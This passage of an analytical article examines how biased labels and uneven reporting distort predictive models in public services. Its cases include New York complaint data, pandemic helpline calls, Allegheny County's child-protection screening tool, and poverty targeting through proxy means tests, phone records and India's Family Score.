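Boxer and colleagues estimated π from a building's age, size, basement and other structural features. They estimated each household's chance of calling from the neighbourhood's population, and assumed that households decide independently. If each household has a 5% chance of calling, then r is 14% in a building with three flats and 92% in a building with fifty. If π is 50% for both buildings and nobody calls from either, the chance of a hidden problem falls only to 46% in the small building, but to 7% in the large one.

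The researchers fitted this model to 1.6 million complaints over eight winters. Separately, they ranked buildings that had called at least once by calls per flat per day, comparing each with others of similar size that had problems of similar length. In both analyses, people complained less in neighbourhoods with more elderly residents, more households with children and more people who spoke an Asian language and limited English. One small area of Staten Island consisted of three buildings for elderly people, with 265 flats in total. Residents made 12 heating complaints in the whole period, although the buildings had features that usually go with heating failures.

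People complained less about heating failures where rents were higher, and more where more residents were unemployed or Black, so under-reporting did not simply follow poverty. Boxer and colleagues suspect that many tenants in expensive buildings don't call 311 because their landlord fixes the boiler. If so, some of the "unreported problems" in their model were fixed quickly or never arose. The model can't separate these cases from real under-reporting, because it assumes that a neighbourhood's social make-up affects whether people call but not whether the heating breaks down. The researchers had no independent record of heating failures to check this against.

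In the same city, areas with more Black residents were slower to report problems with street trees but quicker to complain about heating. An agency that calculated one reporting rate for each neighbourhood and applied it to every kind of call would therefore make new errors.

Because floods spread, they allow another estimate of π. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, reasoned that an area with no reports has probably flooded if its neighbours have. Their model raises an area's chance of flooding for each flooded neighbour and lowers it for each dry one. It also lets the chance of a report vary with the area's income, race, age, education and home ownership. Suppose nobody has called from either of two areas, and their neighbours imply an 85% chance that each has flooded. If people in the first area report 80%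 of floods, the formula gives a 53% chance of an unreported flood there. If people in the second report only 30%, the chance is 80%, so an inspector should visit the second area first.

The researchers fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours of Hurricane Ida in 2021, when 177 of New York's 2,221 census tracts had reported street flooding. They tested it on reports from the following days. Given one tract that later reported a flood and one that didn't, the model ranked the first higher 68% of the time. Ranking tracts by how many neighbouring tracts had reported flooding was correct 65% of the time.

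A version of the model that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere also scored 68%, so letting the rate vary by neighbourhood did not improve the ranking. It did change who would get help. If the city sent inspectors to the 100 silent tracts with the highest estimated risk, the version with varying rates would serve more non-White residents and more people without a high school degree than the same-rate version, bringing the population served closer to the make-up of all silent tracts. Using pooled data from three storms, Agostini and colleagues estimated that the reporting rate was 24% higher for White residents than for Black residents.

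Neither test shows whether those extra inspections would find floods. Later reports come from the same residents, so a flood in a tract where nobody ever calls goes uncounted. Inspections should match the distribution of floods, which may differ from the distribution of people. The researchers also ran simulations in which they knew where the floods were, and the version with varying rates did much better than the alternatives. But they had generated those floods with the same model, which gave it an advantage.

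### How under-reporting feeds on itself

According to Boxer and colleagues, New York inspects residential buildings mostly in response to complaints. A problem that nobody reports is therefore less likely to be fixed and less likely to enter the city's records. If the city then trains a system to predict need using what its inspectors found, the system will reproduce the pattern of complaints.

Suppose two districts each have 100 faults a year. Residents report 80 of them in the first district and 40 in the second, and inspectors confirm every one. A model trained on confirmed faults predicts twice as many in the first district. The city follows the model when it assigns 30 spare inspections, sending 20 to the first district and 10 to the second. If each inspection finds an unreported fault, the city's records will contain 100 faults in the first district and 50 in the second. The ratio is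 still two to one, which appears to confirm the model, and the city will train next year's version on the same pattern. Inspectors have found every fault in the first district and only half of those in the second, but according to the city's records, the second district has fewer problems and its share of inspections looks fair.

This can get worse over time. Kontokosta and Hong note that people are less likely to report a problem if they don't expect the government to respond. Residents of the second district may stop calling after a few years of unrepaired faults, and the fall in calls will look like an improvement.

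These studies provide evidence for separate parts of the loop, mainly unequal reporting and inspections that follow complaints. None of them followed a city as it retrained a model on its own inspections, so they don't show how quickly the error grows in practice. Liu and colleagues report that New York's parks department was considering inspections in areas with low estimated reporting rates, which would produce records that don't depend on residents' calls.

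Child-abuse hotline referrals carry the same risk, and the agency's own decisions can also become the label that a model is trained to predict. Officials also have a reason to influence the figures when their careers depend on them, as with Beijing's 12345 hotline.

### Comparing a helpline with its own past

Call counts are more useful for tracking change on a single line than for comparing countries. If the share of distressed people who call stays the same from one month to the next, calls rise or fall by the same percentage as distress. Suppose one in ten distressed people calls a helpline in one country and one in fifty in another. If distress rises by 35% in both countries, calls will rise by 35% in both. But comparing the totals would suggest that the first country has five times as many distressed people, even when both have the same number.

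Brülhart and colleagues used this approach in a 2021 *Nature* study of mental-health helplines during the pandemic. They collected data on 8 million calls to 23 helplines in 19 countries, and compared each period's calls with the same helplines' calls before Covid. According to CIDRAP's *Amid COVID, a 35% surge in calls to mental health helplines*, calls peaked in the sixth week of the local outbreak at 35% above the pre-Covid level. By week 11 they were only 6.2% above it. A survey of the same countries could not easily have tracked distress from week to week, and callers raised their own concerns rather than answering a researcher's questions.

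The content of the calls also changed. Up to the end of June 2020, the share of calls about fear rose by 2.4 percentage points and the share about loneliness by 1.5 points, while the share about relationships fell by 2.5 points from 37%. The researchers concluded that worries about the pandemic had replaced people's usual worries rather than worsened them.

The shares alone don't establish this. If a helpline gets 10% more calls and 34.5% of all its calls are now about relationships, it gets about 38 relationship calls for every 37 it used to get, even though their share has fallen. The figures do show that fear and loneliness made up a larger share of the growth than of earlier calls.

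The method also depends on people staying equally willing and able to call, and a lockdown can change both. Among women aged 30 and under, the share of calls about violence rose by 0.9 percentage points. Calling about a violent partner is probably harder when he is at home all day, so violence may have increased more than the calls suggest. But people stuck at home also have more time to call, and news coverage may remind them that the helpline exists.

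Call counts also depend on how many calls a helpline can answer. Some helplines couldn't answer every call at first and then added staff, so the researchers regard their totals as a low estimate of the true rise. They think the mix of topics is still representative, because helplines don't screen calls before answering, so whether a call is answered doesn't depend on its topic.

The University of Freiburg's *The pandemic's impact on mental health* (2021) reports that in the United States, Germany and France, calls about suicide tended to increase when governments tightened restrictions and to decrease when they made financial support more generous. Policies changed at different times in different places, so a single worldwide event is less likely to explain the pattern. But governments usually tightened restrictions when outbreaks were getting worse, so the effects of the two are hard to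 separate completely.

Comparisons between countries are much weaker. In *Mental health concerns during the pandemic as revealed by helpline calls*, one of the study's authors recalls that early data from Switzerland's national helpline showed no significant increase in calls, while Germany's largest helpline showed a noticeable one. The Swiss may have been less distressed because their lockdown was fairly mild, but they may also have been less inclined to ring a helpline. The call counts don't show which explanation is right.

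## Child-protection scores that predict an agency's own decisions

Calls to a child-protection hotline are reports too, and people report some families far more often than others. Software that scores these calls has a further problem, because it often learns to predict the agency's own actions. The best-documented case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. The county has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh.

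### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania counties must investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. Most reports fall outside that category and usually allege that a parent isn't looking after a child properly. Hotline staff choose whether to investigate these, and between April 2010 and May 2016 they closed 52% without an investigation. The tool helps staff only with this choice.

In 2014 Allegheny County hired a team of academics to build its hotline screening model. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California. The county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes their methodology. They used 76,964 records, each for a child named in a report between April 2010 and April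 2014. They tested more than 800 features, covering earlier reports, jail, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, public mental-health and drug treatment, and neighbourhood poverty, and kept 112. They left out race, which had done little to improve accuracy.

When a report comes in, the software scores each child in the household from 1 to 20, where 20 means that the child's predicted risk is in the top 5%. Staff see only the highest score in the household. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, an April 2024 review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes two defaults. The system selects "investigate" if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, and "close" if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and often do. The investigators who later visit the family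 never see the score.

### Two labels, neither of them maltreatment

The developers wanted to predict serious harm, but they found only 21 children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after someone reported a concern about them, which was too few. They also could not use investigators' formal findings of maltreatment, because these were not very meaningfully defined for the kind of report the tool would score.

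They chose two outcomes as labels, each measured over two years: a new report for children whose report staff had closed, and removal from home into foster care for children whom staff had investigated. On average, 49% of children had a new report and 9% entered foster care.

A new report shows that somebody was worried enough to call. The caller may be wrong or calling about something much less serious than abuse, and a child can suffer for years without anyone calling. Removal is stronger evidence, because a court has to order it. But a court can act only on cases that reach it, and it orders removal when a danger is imminent and unresolved. If a family accepts help and the danger passes, the child stays at home and the label records no removal, even though the child's need was real.

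In the tool's first version, staff saw whichever of the two scores was higher. A family could therefore get a high score because people were likely to call about it again. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services now says the re-referral model "lacked face validity", meaning it didn't appear to measure the right thing, because high scores could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect. Later versions predict only removal, but staff used the first version until November 2018, so the re-referral score had been in use for more than two years. The default to investigate was less affected because it had always depended only on the removal score.

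### Selective labels

Dropping the re-referral label left a problem that statisticians call selective labels. The county's records show only what happened to a child after the choice staff made, and staff did not choose at random. The records don't show what would have happened to an investigated child if staff had closed the report instead.

The developers knew this. They wrote that the ideal data would follow children for two years after a report with no investigation, services or foster care, and that such data never exist in child protection. They also warned against a model that would only reproduce the past decisions of hotline staff. Their remedy was to predict each outcome conditionally, so that the removal score estimates the chance of removal *if staff investigate*:

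what the model learns: P(removal within two years | features, staff investigated)

what staff would like to know: P(serious harm | features, nobody intervenes)

Training the model only on investigated reports avoids treating a report closed without investigation as proof that the child was safe. But it can overstate the chance of removal, because staff decide whom to investigate partly from what the caller says, and the model lacks most of those details. Suppose 100 children have identical county records. Staff investigate the 40 with the most alarming calls, and courts remove ten of them. If staff had investigated the other 60, courts would have removed three. The removal rate for the whole group would be 13%, but the model, trained only on the 40, predicts 25% for any child with that record.

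The label can also favour people whom officials rarely see, as an invented example shows. A neighbour reports two families, the Millers and the Clarks. Staff investigate, correctly conclude that the children are safe, and close both cases. The children remain safe for the next two years. The Millers receive food benefits and Mrs Miller attends a public mental-health clinic, so nurses and caseworkers see the children often. The Clarks have more money and pay for a private therapist. Suppose the chance of a new report within two years is 60% for the Millers and 15% for the Clarks, and that 5% of new reports lead to a mistaken removal.

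A model that perfectly predicted new reports would score the Millers at 60% and the Clarks at 15%. If it perfectly predicted removals instead, the scores would be 3% and 0.75%. Both scores are lower, but the Millers still look four times as dangerous as the Clarks. Past records would match this difference, because families like the Millers did lose their children four times as often.

Better investigators would solve only part of this problem. If they never removed a safe child, both families would correctly score zero. But danger can go unnoticed in families officials rarely see, just as diabetes can in patients who rarely see a doctor. Removal records would then make families like the Clarks look safer than they are, even if investigators and courts made no mistakes.

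A more accurate model would not necessarily help either. In January 2017 the developers tried a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. When each model flagged the riskiest quarter of cases, the random forest identified 77% of the children who later entered foster care, compared with 58% for the original. The new model may have been better at predicting danger, at predicting which families the agency tends to act on, or both, and removal records can't separate the two.

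### Poverty in the records, injuries in the hospital

Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, made a related criticism in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. Middle-class parents can pay privately for therapy, drug treatment and child care, which do not appear in the county's data. Poor parents use public services, whose records go into the score. She argued that the tool therefore treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

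The list of features partly supports her. At least 16 of the 71 variables in the first removal model recorded whether people in the household received food, cash or disability benefits. But the list doesn't include the weights, so it doesn't show whether benefits raised or lowered a family's score. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites evidence that poverty is strongly associated with maltreatment and probably causes some of it, so even a well-designed model might use signs of poverty. Benefits may therefore predict both real danger and closer official attention, and the practical question is how much the score reflects each.

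The developers' best answer was to compare scores with injuries. They linked the county's records to those of the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh and used each child's highest removal score.

| Reason for hospital visit | Children with a score of 1 | Children with a score of 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical assault | 0.18% | 3.14% | 17 |
| Self-inflicted injury (ages 7 to 17) | 0.03% | 0.65% | 21 |
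| Accidental fall | 3.79% | 5.25% | 1.4 |

This is good evidence that the removal score tracks real harm to some extent, because hotline staff and family courts do not decide who arrives at an emergency department with injuries. The small ratio for falls also supports this. If high-scoring families went to hospital more, or if their visits were more likely to appear in the data, falls should have risen about as steeply as assaults.

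Some of these high scores may have come after the injury, since a hospital can report a child it is worried about, so the developers looked at scores from the two years before a visit. Children who came in after an assault had averaged 15.0, compared with 12.0 for children who had fallen. A weaker test used deaths and near-deaths. The quarter of reports with the highest removal scores included 60 of the 123 involving children with such an event in their history, but for most of these children the event had already happened or was the reason for the report.

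The hospital comparison does not settle Eubanks's objection. It shows that high scorers had more injuries on average, but she was concerned with families who face the same level of danger and have different amounts of contact with the state. A check like the one Obermeyer and colleagues made for hospital patients would address this by taking families with the same score and comparing children's injuries between those who use many public services and those who use few. The published check doesn't make this comparison, and it leaves the re-referral score untested because the developers compared injuries only with the removal score. Hospital records also depend on doctors' judgement. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several older studies suggesting that doctors are more likely to report abuse when a child is Black and to overlook it when a child is White.

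Many of the people who deal with the system distrust the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a 2022 study in which Stapleton and colleagues held discussions with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and charity managers. Most responses were negative. Participants saw the software as an extension of surveillance by an agency that punishes families, and some wanted the money to go to families instead. The county thinks these concerns did not appear justified, partly because nobody had shown the participants the research on racial gaps. That research may answer the worry about racial bias, but it does little to address a parent's objection to having her mental-health records used by the tool.

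### The Stanford evaluations

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool twice under contract to the county. Their first study compared about 31,000 children reported in the 18 months or so before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), they counted a decision to investigate as correct if the investigator opened a case for services or if somebody reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to close a report as correct if nobody reported the child again within two months.

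By these measures, decisions to investigate became moderately more accurate and decisions to close became slightly less accurate. The researchers found no improvement in consistency between staff, but with only 11 staff to compare, they could have detected only a large improvement. Staff also often disagreed with the tool, investigating only 61% of the children whose score was in the "mandatory" range.

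Case openings are a useful measure because investigators hadn't seen the score and so couldn't just agree with it. But an investigator who has always opened cases more readily on families like the Millers will keep doing so, and each new case will count as a success for the tool. The other half of the measure is new reports, which the county later rejected as a label. About two-thirds of the children whose reports staff had "inaccurately" closed were Black, but the county cautioned that if the public reports Black families too readily, a correct decision to close a report can look like a mistake.

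The second study covered October 2019 to March 2021. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, published in September 2023, reports that staff had become less likely to investigate low-scoring children and much more likely to investigate high-scoring ones. Investigated children were also less likely to be removed from their homes within six months. The evaluators reasoned that if the tool directs help to the right families, fewer of them should need drastic intervention later.

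That is plausible, but removals would also fall if courts became more reluctant to order them, or if fewer people reported families during the pandemic, which overlapped with the study. The researchers therefore compared these children with those in abuse cases, which the county must investigate whatever their score. Removals fell less in that group, and the change was not statistically significant, which is some evidence that the tool contributed to the fall. The share of investigations that led to an open case also fell, by 20% where staff used the tool, but it fell by 18.4% in the abuse cases, so the tool probably did not cause that decline.

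### Smaller racial gaps

The newest evidence is a 2026 paper by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that staff were free to close. Two of the three built the tool, so they know it in detail but also have a stake in the answer.

Before the tool launched, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the launch. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, it narrowed by 6 points, or 65%. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted, probably because the default to investigate applies to children of both races.

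Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that the tool also cut the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 percentage points, about half, by comparing changes in these reports with changes in the abuse cases that the tool does not affect. This estimate is less certain than the one for investigations because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The second Stanford study had found that the removal gap disappeared, but that result wasn't statistically significant either.

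A smaller gap could harm children if it came from ignoring real differences in danger. The researchers therefore estimated the gap between Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. It fell from roughly 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. They also looked for missed cases, in which staff closed a report and a child entered foster care within six months. Such cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving White children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children.

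These findings suggest that staff with the tool treat Black and White families more alike than staff did without it. They are much weaker evidence that the tool's label is valid, because Rittenhouse and colleagues could not observe "potential for future maltreatment". They used foster-care placement within six months as a proxy, which is nearly the same outcome the tool predicts. If staff leave a child at home and nobody reports her again, the decision counts as correct however badly she is treated.

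A score can also narrow the racial gap without measuring danger accurately. If the county drew lots to decide which reports to investigate, the gap would disappear, but the decisions would be unrelated to danger. A score trained on a biased label can still reduce the gap if decisions made without it were worse. Evidence from Michigan suggests that removal may well be a biased label. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research there by Baron and colleagues, who found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If the same is true in Allegheny County, a model that perfectly predicts removal will overstate the danger to Black children.

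The most encouraging result for such tools comes from a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, which measured harm to children rather than decisions by officials. As Rittenhouse and colleagues recount, Grimon and Mills gave staff there access to a similar score for some reports and not for others, and found that access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. But the trial tested a different model, in a county where only 4% of the children in the system were Black. The results also suggested that the score helped by freeing staff to concentrate on other details of the allegation. If so, the trial supports giving staff a score but doesn't show that removal was the right outcome to predict.

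### Shelter use as a label for homelessness

Allegheny County has also worked on a system that would offer people money instead of investigating them. Tenants facing eviction can apply for help with their rent, but they have to know about the scheme, join a waiting list and produce documents, and many lose their homes while they wait. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that would rank everyone facing eviction, whether or not they had applied. It would select 100 people each month, as many as the county can help.

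The models predict whether a tenant facing eviction will use homelessness services, such as a shelter, within 12 months. About 2% of these tenants do. Of the 100 people the best models selected, about 20 did, compared with 15 if the county picked those who had been homeless most recently. In a live test that began in September 2022, the researchers made a list of 100 people and left the county's normal process unchanged. Over the following year, 22 of them used homelessness services, and 17 of those 22 had neither asked for rent help nor received any, so a waiting list would not have found them.

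The system can now score people who have not expressed a need, in Bradshaw's sense, but its label counts them as homeless only if they turn to a homelessness service. Someone who loses her flat and sleeps on a friend's sofa, in her car or on the street otherwise counts as housed. Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the error is small in Pittsburgh's climate, because most homeless people there use a shelter at some point in the winter. In the county's most recent one-day count, 83% of homeless people were in shelters. That suggests the error is small for people on the street, but a one-day count is unlikely to find many who are staying with friends.

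The label is also selective. Of the 100 people on the test list, 12 received rent help through the normal process, and eight of them did not later use homelessness services. The label counts those eight as people who didn't need help, although the help may have kept them in their homes. A model trained on such records will tend to give lower scores to the kinds of people the old system helped successfully.

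The model is also much better at finding people who have been homeless before. It found 55% of those who became homeless again but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, although the two groups were about the same size. Its strongest predictor was the number of days since a person's last spell of homelessness, and mental-health crises in the county's records also counted heavily, so it has little data for predicting homelessness among people with no such history.

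In the group that the researchers examined from September 2021, more than 80% of the people who received rent help had never been homeless. Under the model, most of the help would go to people who had been homeless before. That could be a better use of the money if they are in greater danger, but it would leave out nearly everyone at risk of homelessness for the first time. The researchers were considering a separate model for these people, along with more sources of data.

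## Estimating poverty from purchases, phone records and possessions

Allegheny County can rank tenants because its agencies have spent years recording jail stays, clinic visits and nights in shelters. Many governments in poorer countries don't know what a family earns, because so many people farm for themselves or work for cash. When these governments want to give money to poor households, they often use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from easily checked traits such as housing and possessions. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) lists Colombia's Sisbén registry, Pakistan's BISP and Mexico's Progresa among the schemes that use such a test.

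The test starts with a survey in which interviewers ask a few thousand households what they have consumed, including food they grew themselves. Statisticians turn the answers into a figure for consumption per person, then use regression to find the weights that best predict the logarithm of consumption from traits such as household size, building materials and ownership of a radio. Officials collect the same traits from everyone who might qualify, apply the weights, and offer transfers to households whose predicted consumption is below the cut-off. In machine-learning terms, the traits are the features and surveyed consumption is the label. The score can be wrong because the formula predicts consumption badly, the survey measured it badly, or consumption is a poor guide to actual need.

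### Why the poorest look better off than they are

Two families of five may have the same mud walls, tin roof and radio, but one gets by while the other goes hungry because its harvest failed. The formula predicts the same consumption for both, close to the average for families with those traits, and so overstates the second family's consumption. The poorest households in a country tend to consume less than their traits suggest, so the formula overstates consumption for most of them. In the same way, it understates consumption for most of the richest.

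The size of the error depends on R², the share of the variation in log consumption that the formula explains. For households at a given true level of log consumption:

average prediction = mean + R² × (true value − mean)

This follows because prediction errors in linear regression are uncorrelated with the predictions. The covariance between predictions and true values therefore equals the variance of the predictions, which is R² times the variance of the true values. Dividing by the variance of the true values gives a slope of R². The formula is exact if predictions and true values jointly follow a bell curve, and is otherwise the best straight-line approximation.

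Suppose R² is 0.5 and a household's consumption is 1.2 log points below the mean, or about 30% of the typical level. On average, the formula predicts consumption 0.6 log points below the mean, or about 55% of the typical level, which is over 80% too high. With an R² of 0.6, the prediction would still be about 60% too high. These R² values are realistic, since the models for Malawi and Tanzania in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries* (Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann, 2024) had values between 0.54 and 0.62.

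An official could easily overlook the problem. If he measures the consumption of all the households predicted to be at 55%, the average (on the log scale) will be close to the prediction. The error appears only when he starts with households that are truly at 30% and looks up their predictions.

The bunching also means few predictions fall below a fixed line. Suppose log consumption follows a bell curve, R² is 0.5, and the government sets the cut-off at the consumption level that separates out the poorest fifth of households. Only about 12% of households will have predictions below it, and the exclusion error will be 61% and the inclusion error 33%. If the government instead enrols the fifth of households with the lowest predictions, both errors will be 43%. These figures assume perfect survey data and no change in anyone's circumstances since the survey.

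### Errors in nine African countries

Real tests have done worse. *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) covers several versions, tried on survey data from nine African countries. The standard tests filtered out many people who weren't poor but also excluded many who were. Yamin gives the published averages for a basic test as 72% exclusion error and 37% inclusion error. *Targeting Poor Households and Poor Individuals* (van de Walle, 2017), a set of slides on an earlier version of the study, gives 80% and 50% when the poorest fifth count as poor. The exclusion error in the slides ranges from 55% to 100%, so in at least one country the test found none of the poor households.

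In an article for the IMF (2017), the same three economists report that predictions for the poorest fifth were 50% to 100% too high, about what the regression formula implies. Ethiopia's test missed 95% of poor households and Nigeria's missed 55%.

They also simulated what each method would do to the poverty rate, which was 20% before any transfers. The budget in each country was just enough to lift everyone to the poverty line if the government knew exactly who was below it and by how much.

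| Who receives the money | Average poverty rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Everyone, in equal amounts | 17.1% |
| Households with children under 14 | 17.0% |
| Households that a basic proxy means test selects | 16.3% |
| The same test, fitted by quantile regression | 15.5% |
| Households that a test with more features selects | 15.4% |
| Households hit by drought, flood or livestock death | 19.6% |

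A basic test therefore beat equal payments to everyone by less than one percentage point. Quantile regression did somewhat better because it can predict a low percentile of consumption for households with given traits instead of the average, which corrects some of the overestimation of the poorest households' consumption. But the poverty rate is a crude measure of success, because it counts only people who cross the poverty line. It misses a transfer that keeps a destitute family fed but still below the line, so the table may undervalue methods that reach the very poorest.

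The simulations in the table also leave out delay and administrative cost. Once Brown and colleagues allowed for the time a test takes to implement and for changes in people's circumstances, simpler rules reduced the poverty rate more on average.

Yamin uses the same predictions but changes how payments are calculated from them. Governments usually treat each prediction as exact, so a budget meant for the largest shortfalls goes to the households with the lowest predictions, some of which are low by chance. His rule adjusts each estimated shortfall for its uncertainty, using the spread of estimates across all households, and then divides the money. In simulations with surveys from nine African countries, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual rule with the same budget and predictions. It achieved 24.5% of the improvement that a government with perfect information could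 make, compared with 14.6% under the usual rule. Yamin's measure of improvement penalises payments that take people above the poverty line, which not every government would regard as a loss. A large gap remains however improvement is measured, and Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, argue that planners should weigh better prediction against helping more people.

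### Mistakes in the survey itself

All these error rates are measured against surveyed consumption, which can itself be wrong. Dietrich and colleagues examined the effect of such survey errors using an experiment in Tanzania that had randomly assigned about 4,000 households to eight ways of measuring consumption. Some households recalled what they had consumed over a past period, and others kept a diary for 14 days. Recall tends to miss things, especially in large households, where the person answering may not know what everyone else has eaten. The poverty rate was 44% when measured by recall and 37% when measured by diary.

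This is label bias, and it makes large households look poorer than they are. Dietrich and colleagues trained one test on recall data and another on diary data, then checked both against the diaries for the same households. They were almost equally accurate, at 70% and 72%, but the recall test classed 53% of households as poor and the diary test only 39%. With a fixed budget, using the recall test would spread the money over more people, so each of the poorest would get less.

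To count this harm, they weighted each transfer by how poor the recipient was:

weight = (poverty line ÷ household's consumption per person)^ρ

ρ measures how much a society minds inequality. At 0, it doesn't matter who gets the money, and at 1, a dollar counts twice as much for a household at half the poverty line as for one at the line. The welfare loss relative to perfect targeting was up to 5 percentage points larger with the recall test than with the diary test, and this extra loss made up nearly 30% of the recall test's total loss. The difference was about 8 points for smaller households and less than 3 for larger ones. A government with only recall data would also evaluate its test with that data, so it would not see the extra loss.

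Choosing a fixed share of households avoids part of the problem. *A very poor means test?* found that errors in measuring consumption raised targeting errors by 10% to 34% when the government used a poverty line of $1.25 a day. The measurement errors had little effect when it selected a fixed share, such as the poorest 30%, because they hardly changed the ranking of households. A fixed share also keeps the number of recipients from rising, which would shrink everyone's payment.

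The season in which training data are collected also affects which households a test identifies as poor. In Malawi, where interviews ran through a whole year, 61% of households were poor in the harvest season and 69% in the lean season. Dietrich and colleagues trained a test on each season's data and applied both to households interviewed in the harvest season. The two tests disagreed on 16% of smaller households and 5% of larger ones. For a moderate value of ρ, the lean-season test lost almost 5 percentage points more welfare than the harvest-season test. Household traits barely change between seasons, so a formula based on them can't detect seasonal changes in hunger.

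A rejected family would struggle to discover any of this. Dietrich and colleagues looked at ten public programmes in East Africa that used such tests and found that only one had published its full weights. Governments have a reason to keep the weights secret, because households that know them can alter their answers.

### Phone records in Togo

A proxy means test still requires someone to record the traits of every household, which can take too long in an emergency. In 2020, Togo's government launched a cash programme called Novissi in response to the pandemic, but had no registry of poor households. For a later round in the country's poorest rural areas, it used phone records to choose recipients.

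*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate poverty from phone records. Researchers surveyed a sample of mobile subscribers and matched their answers to their phone records, such as how often they called and how much they used mobile money. An algorithm learned which patterns went with poverty and then estimated how poor the other subscribers were. The government could pay those it estimated to be poorest through their phones, without sending anyone to visit them.

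The phone model's exclusion errors were 4% to 21% lower than those of the geographic rules the government had considered, which would have paid people in the poorest areas. These are relative changes, so if a geographic rule missed 60 of every 100 poor people, the phone model would miss between 47 and 58. The phone model's exclusion errors were 9% to 35% higher than those of methods that need a full household registry, such as a proxy means test, but this comparison was hypothetical because no such registry existed.

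The case for phone data is therefore strongest when a government has to act quickly and has little other data. Even then, a phone model can't score people who have no phone. In the rural round, the evidence was also weaker because the phone survey did not measure consumption, so the researchers used a proxy means test to decide who was truly poor. If the phone model made the same error as that test, the error would have counted as a correct answer.

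Later work suggests that such models need regular updating. In *Moving Targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) found that ordinary proxy means tests in six countries lost roughly 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy a year. Programmes typically wait five to eight years before updating, which at that rate means a loss of 7 to 15 points. Part of the loss comes from outdated weights and part from outdated information about households. Phone records solve the second problem because they arrive continuously, but the weights may go out of date faster if falling prices or new services change how people use their phones.

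A model may also miss changes in a person's life, even when its records are recent. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), by several of the same researchers, reports on a randomised trial of the Novissi payments. Surveys found that recipients had better food security and mental health than people who received nothing. Predictions from phone data did not show similar gains. A model that is fairly good at telling richer people from poorer ones across a country can still be of little use for detecting a change in one person over a few months.

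### The Family Score in Andhra Pradesh

India's state governments hold far more data on their citizens than Togo did. On 8 September 2026 the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur presented its Family Score system to the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. According to ETV Bharat's *IIT Kanpur Develops Family Score To Determine Potential Beneficiaries Of Government Schemes* (2026), the system rates families' social and economic status from 15 government datasets, without a new door-to-door survey. Rediff describes it as an ensemble of conventional machine-learning models, so several models contribute to each score. It sorts families into categories that officials could use to decide whom to help.

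Nitin Saxena, one of the institute's leaders, told ETV Bharat that the team trained and tested the model on scores from a statewide survey. A test against those scores treats the survey as free of error, so the best any model can do is match it. The test therefore can't show that the system outperforms conventional surveys at determining a household's circumstances, as the institute says it can.

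The claim could still be true. Suppose a survey score equals a family's actual living standard plus a random error, perhaps because an interviewer was careless or someone misunderstood a question. A model trained on many thousands of families averages out these errors. Its own weakness is that families with identical records can have different living standards. The model will be closer to the truth than the survey if:

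variance in living standards among families with the same records < variance of the survey's random error

For example, if survey errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and families with the same records differ by 8, a well-trained model will estimate a typical family's poverty more accurately than the survey does, but if such families differ by 15, the survey will be more accurate. The model's agreement with the survey can't show which is more accurate, because both kinds of variation reduce it. Averaging removes only random error, so if the survey consistently makes large households look poorer than they are, as recall did in Tanzania, the model will learn to do the same.

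To support its claim, the institute would need a third measure that is more accurate than both the survey and the Family Score. It could pick a random sample of families, measure their living standards through careful repeat visits, and compare the results with their original survey scores and their Family Scores. It would also need to report errors separately for the poorest families, since the average error can be small even when errors for that group are large. None of the three outlets that covered the announcement reports an error rate. "Outperform" might also mean that the system is more accurate than an old survey because its records are newer. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a new survey.

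The stronger argument for the Family Score is that, once trained, it can cheaply score families as their records change. It can only score families who appear in the datasets, but NDTV (2026) reports that the meeting also discussed a comprehensive citizen database, which would presumably widen coverage. Even so, the state would have to repeat the survey from time to time to check whether the weights were still accurate.

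### What consumption leaves out

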